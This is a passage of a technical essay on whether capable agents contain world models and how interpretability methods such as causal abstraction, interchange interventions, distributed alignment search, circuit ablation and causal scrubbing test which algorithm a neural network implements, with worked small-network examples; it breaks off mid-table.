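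Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with some probability p, and we want to extract p from the agent's choices. We offer the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- step left now, then pull the lever ten times, with the door opening at most r times
- step right now, then pull the lever ten times, with the door opening more than r times

The agent's first step shows which option it has chosen, so we don't need to watch it pull the lever. We repeat the test with different values of r. If p is 0.7, there is about a 65 percent chance that the door opens more than six times in ten pulls, so an ideal agent steps right when r is 6. There is about a 62 percent chance that it opens at most seven times, so the agent steps left when r is 7. Because the agent switches at 7 out of 10, we estimate that p is 0.7. More pulls give a finer estimate.

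An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose an event has probability p = 0.7 and the goals have depth 1,001. If an agent always achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate, the error in estimating p from its behaviour is at most 0.022. For an agent that achieves only 10 percent, the error is at most 0.065. But for a rare event with p = 0.001, the first agent's error can be as large as 0.0015, which is more than p itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event is possible.

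The theorem does not apply to agents that optimise only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it performs perfectly. To choose the action most likely to open a door immediately, the agent only has to identify the best action, so its choice does not reveal how likely that action is to work.

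They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random. Their failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always has at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices reveal nothing. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be good only at much simpler goals, each offering a choice between two sequences of steps.

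Cifuentes's most surprising result is that the theorem holds for agents that cannot see the whole state, even if every state looks the same to them. Such an agent needs knowledge only for its first move, which depends on p. After that it can wander at random, since it has unlimited time and will eventually pull the lever often enough. It may achieve its goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing the environment at all.

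### Where the model is

These theorems cannot distinguish a planner from a lookup table. A table that lists a good action for every goal, stage of progress and state would satisfy the 2025 theorem's assumptions, and the lever questions would yield the same probabilities. Richens and colleagues have shown that the agent's choices contain enough information for someone else to reconstruct the environment. They accept that they have not shown that the agent uses its model to plan, or settled what it knows in any deeper sense.

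Geiger and colleagues object more generally to theorems of this kind, including Conant and Ashby's and the 2024 result. In their view, such theorems put no limit on the mapping used to find the model inside the agent, and leave open how the agent's internal states represent anything. This is the problem of claim (c) in the first section, where a permissive enough mapping lets us find any algorithm in any system.

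The objection applies only partly to the 2025 theorem. The procedure for extracting the probabilities is the same for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions, so nobody can choose a convenient mapping afterwards. It also recovers the environment's real probabilities, up to the stated error. By contrast, older theorems in decision theory let us attribute beliefs and preferences to anything whose choices are consistent enough. Richens and colleagues note that this may mean assigning a world model even to an agent that acts purely at random.

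But the procedure uses the agent's actions, not its activations. Richens and colleagues argue that the model must be present in the activations, because the actions depend on them. That is true in the sense that the activations determine the agent's answers to the lever questions, but it doesn't follow that any group of units represents p, or that changing some internal value would make the agent behave as if p were different. A later section covers experiments that look for such models inside trained networks.

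### Garrabrant's question

A model of the world is only part of what people usually mean by an agent. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked on LessWrong whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Roughly, a system with agent-like architecture has a model of the world and a goal, and it searches through possible outputs for one that the model predicts will achieve the goal. Garrabrant admitted that the question was not well specified. The difficulty is to find definitions that make the answer "yes" without making it trivial, as it would be if "agent-like behaviour" meant behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce.

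Garrabrant conjectured that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He did not count a giant lookup table that behaves like an agent as a direct counterexample, because finding the right table might require an agent-like architecture. Intelligent programmers wrote the replies in Block's conversation machine, for example. Garrabrant also did not accept a program that prints every possible table, because picking out the right one might require an agent too. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention.

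This deals with the table, but it means the conjecture is no longer only about what is inside the system. One commenter asked about the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. Any search that produced the routine may have happened as the wasp's ancestors evolved. Garrabrant was inclined to count evolution as agent-like, though he suspected that it might not get much beyond wasp-like behaviour without producing something more agent-like. Neural networks raise the same problem. Training searches for weights that give good results, so the training procedure could satisfy a generous reading of the conjecture whatever the finished network contains. Only a version restricted to the finished system would let us infer its structure from its behaviour.

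LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* indexes posts on the question, including several later attempts to make it precise. John Wentworth wrote about it in 2021 and 2022, and Alex Altair published a step towards a formal version in 2024. Altair's post sets out the approach of Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* describes a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. The word "probably" allows for exceptions such as the table.

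The companion page *Behavior versus structure* explains why the difference matters to Dovetail. A system that behaves like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others, whereas agent-like structure would produce that behaviour more generally. If the conjecture is true, developers could use a system's performance to bound how agent-like its internal structure is. If it is false, some systems may perform reliably in many environments without being agents, and Dovetail would regard those as less dangerous.

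The conjecture remains unproved. In a paper written at Dovetail, Cifuentes proved a result about one of the ingredients, the world model. His theorem doesn't show that a capable system contains a goal or a search. As the table of good actions shows, it also cannot establish that the system uses a model to make decisions.

### When the function is the explanation

Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, argues that identifying the right input-output function can itself be an explanation, even though such a function has so far seemed to leave out whatever makes a system interesting.

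One of her examples is the control of eye movements. People can hold their eyes still at any position for twenty seconds or more, even in complete darkness. According to a model by Sebastian Seung, a network in the brainstem receives brief signals about the eyes' velocity and adds them to, or subtracts them from, a running total that gives the eyes' current position. In mathematical terms, the network computes an integral to turn velocities into a position. Once we know this, we can make sense of a confusing collection of inputs and outputs, and predict the output for inputs that nobody has recorded.

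Egan is replying to philosophers called the new mechanists, who hold that a model explains a capacity only if it reveals the causal structure of the mechanism behind it. On one version of this view, the variables in the model must correspond to identifiable parts or activities of the mechanism. Seung's integrator does not meet this requirement, because the model doesn't match its variables to particular parts of the network. Egan thinks it still explains something. She agrees that a complete theory would also describe the algorithm and the neural hardware, but she thinks we can have an explanation before we have those descriptions.

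She also holds that the function needs support from facts about the environment. In Marr's theory of vision, an early stage computes how sharply brightness changes across the image. This helps us see only because sharp changes in brightness in our surroundings often mark real boundaries, such as the edges of objects. The same computation might be useless in an environment where they didn't.

Egan's view shows that the objection in the first section applies to some descriptions of behaviour but not others. Every system computes a function, but most don't compute the integral of their input. Naming the function still can't distinguish M from M*, though. This kind of explanation also works best when we already have a short description of the function. We have one for a narrow task such as addition, but not for everything a large language model does.

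Behaviour may also be worth studying when the internals are fully available. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss attempts to find beliefs inside language models. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier, to predict some property of the input from the model's activations. They might label the activations for "China is bigger than the Vatican" as true and those for "Russia is smaller than Hungary" as false. If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, they infer that the model represents truth.

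Friedman and Duede doubt that this is enough to establish belief. People can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer may accept a client's story for the length of a trial. Both states guide what a person says and does, and both can be fairly consistent. Philosophers distinguish them because belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when the context changes, while acceptance can depend on what is at stake. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones could succeed whether the state it detects is belief or acceptance.

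Friedman and Duede propose testing models in many different contexts, varying the evidence and the practical stakes separately, and combining the results with tools that examine the model's internals. Researchers could run a probe in the same range of contexts, though Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data would be a research project in itself. If the activations that a probe classifies as "true" changed when only the stakes changed, that would count against calling them a belief, even if the probe had been accurate on ordinary sentences.

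## Testing an algorithm by changing internal values

Whether a network runs an algorithm depends on which interpretations of its internal states we allow. Philosophers argued about this before large networks existed.

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that if any mapping from physical states to an automaton's states counts, every ordinary physical system runs every finite automaton. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states, p1, p2, p3 and p4. If A stands for "p1 or p3" and B for "p2 or p4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, with each state causing the next. Under this mapping, it runs an automaton that alternates between A and B. The same method works for larger automata, as long as the rock never returns to exactly the same state. In 1992, John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind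 him was running the word processor WordStar.

Putnam was arguing against the view that to have a mind is to run the right program. If a rock runs every program, that view implies that rocks have minds too.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a system must match more than a single run of an automaton, because the automaton's rules also cover states it never visited. If the automaton has two more states, C and D, that lead to each other, the rock needs physical states that would do the same, and Putnam's reading doesn't supply them. The transitions must also be reliable, so that the rock would still have gone from A to B if a cloud had passed over.

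Even this stronger condition is too easy to meet for simple automata. Chalmers pointed out that any system with a clock and a dial can meet it if the automaton takes no input. Each dial setting stands for a starting state, and each combination of setting and time stands for the state the automaton would have reached by then. From any state, the system would go on to the correct next one, although the dial never moves. He therefore turned to automata whose state has several components. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the automaton's rules specify.

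### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues make Chalmers's reply precise by describing both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model has a set of variables, V, each with its possible values, and a set of mechanisms, F, one for each variable. A mechanism computes its variable's value from the variables that feed it. Circuit M has seven variables, and the mechanism for B1 is XNOR applied to A1 and A2. Running a model means computing every value from the inputs onwards, and Run(M) is the full list of resulting values. Forcing a variable to a value is an intervention that replaces its mechanism with a constant. Supplying an input is an intervention of the same kind.

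Let L be the network, the low-level model, and H the algorithm, the high-level one. To compare them we need two translations. One, τ, turns a complete list of the network's values into a complete list of the algorithm's values. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The condition is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same values. Putnam's reading of the rock satisfies something like this equation for one run, with no interventions at all.

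Constructive abstraction also requires τ to respect the network's parts, which the equation alone does not. Each variable X in the algorithm gets its own group of network variables, Π_X, and no network variable belongs to two groups. A map π_X turns the values in the group into a value of X, and τ ignores variables outside every group. These maps determine both τ and ω. If the equation then holds, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. The definition therefore covers Chalmers's "what ifs" through interventions and his parts through the separate groups.

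A map π_X need not cover every value that a group of units could hold. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) builds the maps from values that actually occur. For each input, the map takes the group's activations to the value that the algorithm's variable has on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations in the group but different values of the variable, no such map exists, and the algorithm fails for this choice of groups.

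### A network small enough to check completely

The thirteen-unit network from the first section has three weight matrices. Each row below lists the weights from one of the four units in a layer to the units of the next layer.

| Unit | W1, inputs to first hidden layer | W2, first to second hidden layer | W3, second hidden layer to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, 0 | 1 |
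| 3 | 0, 0, 1, −1 | −1, 1, 0, 1 | −0.99 |
| 4 | 0, 0, −1, 1 | −1, 1, 0, 1 | −0.99 |

*Causal Abstraction* describes a larger network of the same design that uses the factor −(1 − ε) instead of −0.99, where ε is a small number.

Write a for the difference between the first two inputs, ignoring its sign, and b for the difference between the last two. The first two hidden units always add up to a, and the other two to b. Following the weights through to the end gives the output

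y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

With inputs of 0 and 1, y is 0 when a and b are equal and 0.01 when they differ.

As before, we read B1 from the first two hidden units, and we read B2 from the other two in the same way. C is 1 if y is 0 or less. The second hidden layer is not in any group.

An interchange intervention takes the forced value from another input. The base is the input being processed, and the source is the input that supplies the value. Let the base be (0, 0, 1, 1) and the source (0, 1, 1, 1). On the base, both pairs match, the first hidden layer holds 0, 0, 0, 0, and the output is 0, which means "yes". On the source, the first hidden layer holds 0, 1, 0, 0. We run the network on the base again, but replace the first two values in that layer with the source's 0 and 1. The second hidden layer becomes 1, 0, 1, 0 and the output becomes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "no".

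Circuit M gives the same result. B1 is 0 on the source. Putting that value into the run on the base gives B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, so C = 0.

The 16 bases and 16 sources give 256 interchange interventions for B1, another 256 for B2, and 4,096 that replace both from two sources. We don't need to run them all to see that the network always agrees with M, because a swap only replaces a or b with the source's value, and the output is still 0 exactly when a and b are equal.

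Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Here M has an IIA of 100 percent. If we instead match D1 in circuit M* with the first two hidden units, M* predicts that swapping in their values from the source never changes the answer. This is right only when the base and source have the same verdict on the first pair, as they do in half the 256 combinations, so M* scores 50 percent.

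*Causal Abstraction* points out that IIA equals ordinary accuracy when the base and the source are always the same input, because the swap then changes nothing. The test adds to a comparison of behaviour only when the two inputs differ. M and M* have identical outputs on all sixteen inputs, but we can tell which one describes this network by testing pairs of different inputs.

### Adding numbers and comparing sentences

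An algorithm can often be right by luck when there are only two possible answers. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with an imaginary network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. On the base (1, 2, 3), the network answers 6. If we replace its supposed running total with the one from the source (4, 5, 6), the answer should become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network gave 12, and also gave the right number for every other pair of base and source, the match would be hard to explain as luck.

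They then tested trained networks on pairs of artificial English sentences. The task is to say whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The algorithm that produced the correct labels compares matching words in the two sentences, then matching phrases, then the whole sentences. A version of the language model BERT labeled 88.5 percent of the hardest test set correctly. A recurrent network called a BiLSTM labeled 46.3 percent correctly, though both models were nearly perfect on their training data.

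For each kind of phrase in the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues looked for a place in the network that held the relation between the two versions of the phrase. They took 1,000 sentence pairs that the network classified correctly and swapped activations between every two of them, in both directions, which made a million interventions for each location. They looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the answer predicted by the algorithm, and counted a set only if, according to the algorithm, at least one swap in it should change the answer. BERT had a sizeable set of this kind for almost every kind of phrase, while the BiLSTM's sets were much smaller.

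BERT therefore followed parts of the algorithm on some of the examples. The researchers tested each phrase separately, so they didn't show that BERT runs the whole tree at once. Still, the comparison shows what the better network was doing on the sentences it got right, which the two accuracy scores don't.

They also compared interventions with probes, the small classifiers described in the previous section. Probes could find the relation between the object phrases at almost every location tested, but swapping activations had the predicted effect at only a few. A probe can find a value that the network never uses. For example, it would easily find D1 in circuit M*.

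Geiger and colleagues (2025) connect this to what an internal value represents, using three conditions. The value must carry information about some property, the system must use that information in the task, and the value must be capable of being wrong. The first two hidden units in the small network meet all three. They track whether the first pair matches, and the output depends on them. When we set them to 0 and 1 on the base (0, 0, 1, 1), they represent the members of the first pair as different even though they are the same, which makes the network's answer wrong.

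### Why trained networks need a translation

Each variable in the thirteen-unit network has its own units because someone designed it that way. Nothing in training favors this arrangement. Connectionist researchers knew in the 1980s that trained networks tend to spread a piece of information over many units and to use each unit for several pieces. When a network does this, sorting its units into separate groups cannot separate the variables.

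Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a simple example. The network should output "true" only when both of its inputs, x1 and x2, are 1. It has two hidden units:

- h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2
- h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer rotates the input by that angle. The output is correct for all four inputs.

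The obvious algorithm has one variable for each input and then checks that both are 1. Suppose h1 stands for the first variable, the base is (0, 1), and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the first variable with its source value makes both variables 1, so the algorithm outputs "true". The same replacement in the network combines h1 from the source, which is 0.60, with h2 from the base, which is 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The algorithm fails the test with this matching, even though it is the right algorithm.

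The wrong matching still gives the predicted answer for the other fifteen combinations of base and source, so its IIA is about 94 percent and the failure is easy to miss. Most of those fifteen combinations should give "false" whichever value we swap, so they test very little.

Next, we turn the hidden layer back through 20 degrees before making the swap, so that the first coordinate is x1 again and the second is x2. We replace the first coordinate with the source's 1, which gives (1, 1), and turn the result forward again. The hidden units then hold 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The swap works for all sixteen combinations when we make it in the turned coordinates.

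An invertible change of coordinates like this is called a translation. It loses no information, but it changes what counts as a single variable. Geiger and colleagues (2025) say that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. Whether a system implements an algorithm therefore always depends on which class of translations is permitted, such as all the linear ones.

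Circuit M* shows how much depends on that class. Reading D1 as B1 and XNOR(D1, D2) as B2 turns M* back into M, as the first section showed. This works because D2 is the XNOR of the two verdicts, so taking its XNOR with the first verdict cancels the first and leaves the second.

This translation itself computes an XNOR, and no linear translation could replace it. If we treat D1 and D2 as numbers, with C equal to 1 when D2 is above some threshold, then after any swap in linear coordinates the new D2 is the sum of a part from the source and a part from the base. A given change to the source therefore moves D2 in the same direction whatever the base is. But in M, raising B1 from 0 to 1 turns C on when B2 is 1 and off when B2 is 0, so M* fails the test for M if we permit only linear translations. The test becomes empty if we permit any translation, as the next section explains.

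### Learning the rotation

In a real network, nobody knows the right angle beforehand, and a layer may have hundreds of dimensions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues find a rotation by training it, a method they call distributed alignment search (DAS).

1. Choose an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, and freeze the network's weights.
2. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions of the rotated activations each of the algorithm's variables will get.
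3. Run the algorithm on many combinations of a base and one or more sources. Swap its variables and record the answer it gives each time.
4. Run the network on the same inputs and rotate the activations in the chosen layer. Replace the dimensions assigned to each variable with those from the matching source, rotate everything back, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times.
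6. Score the finished rotation by its IIA.

For one variable, the new activations in step 4 are

R⁻¹(P0 R h_base + P1 R h_source),

where h is the list of activations, R is the rotation, P1 keeps the dimensions that belong to the variable, and P0 keeps the rest. A rotation is convenient because undoing it is easy and because the dimensions it produces are at right angles, so replacing one leaves the others alone.

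Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a network with three hidden layers that they had trained on the two-pairs task, which they call hierarchical equality. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the network made no errors on objects that weren't in its training data. They then tested whether the network first computes whether the two objects in each pair match, as circuit M does.

They compared M with two other algorithms that also solve the task perfectly. One works out only the verdict on the first pair in advance. The other stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the computation to the last step. The table below gives IIA for a network with 16 units in each layer and eight dimensions for each variable. The last two rows come from matchings that don't mix units.

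| Variables and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on both pairs, DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verdict on the first pair, DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object, DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Verdicts on both pairs, search over groups of units | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Verdicts on both pairs, unmixed matching closest to DAS | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

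Guessing would score about 0.50. In the first layer, the network behaved exactly as M predicts once the researchers found the right rotation. Without a rotation, the best score was 0.73, and M would have looked like a poor description. Even one dimension for each verdict gave 0.88, and two gave 0.97. By the third layer, the score for both verdicts was no better than guessing, possibly because the network had already combined them.

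The first two algorithms are compatible. Leaving B2 out of M gives the algorithm with only the first verdict, so a network that runs M should also pass the test for that algorithm. In a larger network with 32 units per layer, the algorithm with only the first verdict scored 0.99. The algorithm that stores the first object is a rival to M, and it scored near chance in every layer. Testing only the network's answers could not have ruled out this rival, because all three algorithms give the same answer on every input.

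The researchers also tested whether the space assigned to the verdict actually recorded the objects. If it did, part of that space should hold the first object's identity. They trained a second rotation inside the space to find that part, but IIA stayed between 0.50 and 0.51. The network seems to have discarded the objects' identities and kept only whether they matched.

Each score in the table is the best of three attempts at training the rotation, measured on the same examples the researchers used to train it. They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It couldn't raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the sixteen-number input, so a search over rotations can sometimes find useful structure in a network that has never been trained.

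### A perfect score for the wrong variable

The second experiment used BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs from it in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "a man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "the people are not playing sitars" doesn't entail "the people are not playing instruments".

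A short program solves the task by checking whether the first word entails the second and reversing the result if "not" is present. In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, distributed alignment search (DAS) found 256 dimensions for the relation between the words and another 256 for the negation, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00. The best match using individual, unmixed units scored 0.51.

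BERT had apparently stored "taxi" and "car" in the dimensions for the word relation, and not yet the fact that one entails the other. When the researchers searched inside those dimensions, they found a part that held the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The swap still succeeded because replacing both words also replaces the relation between them.

A perfect IIA shows that the chosen dimensions contain enough information for the rest of the network to derive the variable's value, and that the rest of the network uses them. It doesn't show that the network has already computed the value at that point. The second search distinguished the two experiments, and anyone who wants to say what a network represents has to run a similar one.

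### Ablation and circuits

Often nobody has an algorithm to test, and researchers want to know first which parts of the network matter. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the methods. The basic one, activation patching, replaces the activations of some components while the rest of the network computes as usual. The replacements may be zeros, averages, or values from an altered input. If M(x) is a score for the network's answer to input x, the importance of the components is the drop

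s(x) = M(x) before the replacement − M(x) after it.

Ablation replaces activations to remove the information they carry. Path patching replaces the activation sent along a single connection, so one later component receives a changed output while the others receive the original.

ACDC automates the search. It starts at the output and works backwards, patching one connection at a time. If the score changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. Otherwise, it keeps the connection and moves on to those that feed into it. The remaining connections form the circuit. ACDC is slow on large models because it must run the network again for each connection. Its result also depends on the threshold and the order of the tests. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of every connection from two forward runs and one backward run. It assumes that effects are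 roughly proportional to the change in activation, so its estimates can be misleading when they aren't.

One well-studied circuit continues a repeated sequence. After A B C A B, the next token should be C. In a two-layer, attention-only transformer, a component in the first layer records at each position which token came just before, so the position of C holds a record of B. At the final B, a component in the second layer, called an induction head, attends to the position with that record and predicts the token there, C. Ablating induction heads in such a model harms its ability to use patterns from earlier in the text.

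Barez and colleagues give two scores for a finished circuit. Necessity is the share of performance that disappears when we ablate the circuit. Sufficiency is the share that remains when we ablate everything else. In the thirteen-unit network, setting the first two hidden units to 0 makes it treat every first pair as a match. It is then right on eight inputs out of sixteen, which is no better than guessing, yet the necessity score is only 0.5. Ablating D1 in M* leaves every answer right, so its necessity score is 0.

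Necessity and sufficiency scores show which components produce a behaviour, but not what each one contributes. A circuit could score perfectly on both without our knowing which variables it computes. Few circuits score that well in practice. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour, and that few are small, necessary and sufficient at once. One reason is that networks often have several routes to the same answer. If either of two components can do a job alone, ablating just one changes nothing, so both get a necessity score of 0.

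### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test a proposed explanation of a network's behaviour. The explanation implies that certain inputs are interchangeable at certain points in the network. Researchers replace the activations at those points with activations from inputs that should be equivalent, and measure how well the network still performs. An interchange intervention usually aims to change the answer in a predicted way, whereas scrubbing keeps fixed everything that matters according to the explanation and checks that the behaviour stays the same.

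Suppose the explanation is that the first two hidden units of the small network carry only the verdict on the first pair. The inputs (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1) have the same verdict, but the two units hold 1, 0 for the first input and 0, 1 for the second. If the explanation is right, swapping those values between the two inputs should not change the network's answers, and it doesn't, because the next layer uses only their sum. If such swaps had changed the answers, the units would have been carrying something the explanation left out.

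Scrubbing is better at catching explanations that leave out a dependency than explanations that include a false one. Someone might claim that D1 in M* carries the verdict on the first pair and that the output depends on it. Replacing D1 with its value from another input with the same verdict leaves the behaviour intact, as the claim requires, but this would also happen if the output ignored D1. To find out whether it does, we have to swap in the opposite verdict and see whether the output changes. *Causal Abstraction* describes scrubbing, patching and circuit analysis in the same terms as the interchange test, which makes it easier to see which swaps are missing from an experiment.

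## Why the intervention test can be passed too easily

An interchange test needs a translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues searched only among rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows other translations too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if we allow every invertible translation, a network can pass the test for any algorithm that gives the same outputs, under assumptions that many real networks come close to meeting. They call the translation an alignment map.

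### A map that contains the answers

The theorem has five assumptions:

1. We could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some setting of that layer's activations would produce that output.
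4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task, so its outputs match the algorithm's on every input.

The two-unit network from the previous section, which outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1, is small enough to show how the proof works. Suppose someone claims that it runs a roundabout algorithm that first computes V (1 if the two inputs differ, 0 if they match) and then answers "true" if x1 is 1 and V is 0. This algorithm gives the right answer for all four input pairs, but nothing in the network computes V.

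Our alignment map numbers the four sets of activations and writes the number in both of its new coordinates.

| Input | Activations | V | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.94, 0.34 | 1 | 2, 2 |
| (0, 1) | −0.34, 0.94 | 1 | 3, 3 |
| (1, 1) | 0.60, 1.28 | 0 | 4, 4 |

The first coordinate stands for V. It identifies the input, so we can read V from it. V is 0 when the coordinate is 1 or 4, and 1 when it is 2 or 3.

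With (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first coordinate gives 4, 2. No input produces that pair, so we can choose which activations the map turns it back into. The algorithm combines x1 = 1 from the base with V = 0 from the source and predicts "true", so we choose activations of 1 and 1 because their sum is above the network's threshold of 1.8. There are twelve mixed pairs like this one. We choose activations that give "true" for three and "false" for nine, and the algorithm then has an IIA of 100 percent.

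The general proof does the same thing layer by layer. If we can list the inputs, we can also list the activations they produce, including those that result from swaps in earlier layers. There are more real numbers than items in any list, so the map can give each set of activations a different value in every coordinate. A swap then creates new combinations of coordinates, which the map has to turn back into activations. By the third assumption, some activations lead to the output the algorithm predicts. Slightly different activations lead to the same output, so the map can give each combination its own set of activations.

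In the example, the roundabout algorithm's predictions come from our twelve choices, not from the network. The map is partly a lookup table of the right answers. It meets versions of Chalmers's two demands (correct behaviour in unvisited states and a separate part for each component), but only because the "parts" are coordinates we made up.

The second assumption excludes some pairings. In the thirteen-unit network, the inputs (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both set the whole first hidden layer to 0, so no map could recover the first object's identity from that layer. However, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely loses no information about its input if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third assumption fails if a language model has tokens that no activations could make the most likely, though this seems rare in practice.

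### Training a map to pass

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity to test how well such maps could be learned in practice. Their non-linear maps were reversible neural networks, whose inputs we can compute exactly from their outputs.

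They first repeated the two-pairs experiment from the previous section. With linear maps, IIA for circuit M fell substantially by the third layer, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The earlier experiment's apparent conclusion about where in the network the two verdicts were available therefore holds only for linear maps.

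The researchers also tested untrained networks with random weights. Their most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80 percent for circuit M, compared with about 50 percent from guessing. As training progressed, simpler maps began to score well too.

The results for language models were more extreme. In the task, called indirect object identification, a prompt might say that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone. The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm answers B in the first case and A in the second.

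The models came from the Pythia family and had between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet models of every size reached an IIA of 100 percent with random weights when the map was non-linear. The algorithm could also be matched, with lower scores, to the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task.

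The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers did so only once the model was partly trained. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance.

A model with random weights can't pick the right name, so the map must have learned to do part of the task. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that linear maps can learn part of the task too.

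One algorithm, the rival to M that stores the first object's identity, did not pass. In the two-pairs experiment, it stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the identity was present in the activations but that the reversible network was too weak to use it. So training may fail to find a perfect map even when one exists. This also casts doubt on the conclusion in the previous section that the network had discarded the objects' identities, because Geiger, Wu and colleagues had looked for them only with rotations.

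The best defence of the test is that these maps overfit. Sutter and colleagues partly agree, describing the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. But their trained maps also worked on unseen test examples, so they did not just store the training cases. The maps failed when the test prompts used names absent from training, a result discussed in a later section.

### Several explanations for one network

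Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer. In statistics, a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests similarly determine a unique explanation of a network.

They trained networks small enough to check every candidate. One has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. With a single output unit, such a network has 18 connections, so there are only 2^18 = 262,144 ways to keep some and delete the rest.

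Researchers usually look for an explanation in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. In the first, they looked for circuits that compute XOR without the rest of the network, then asked which logic gates the units in each circuit might represent. They accepted a reading if applying each gate to the values read from earlier units always gave the value read from the later unit. In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that gave each a perfect IIA.

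Every stage produced more than one answer. Many circuits computed XOR perfectly, and each had several consistent interpretations. Both algorithms reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), each in several places in the network.

We can see how this happens in a hand-made network with two hidden units, u = ReLU(x1 + x2) and v = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The network computes u − 2v and outputs 1 if the result is above 1/2.

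| Inputs | u | v | u − 2v |
|---|---|---|---|
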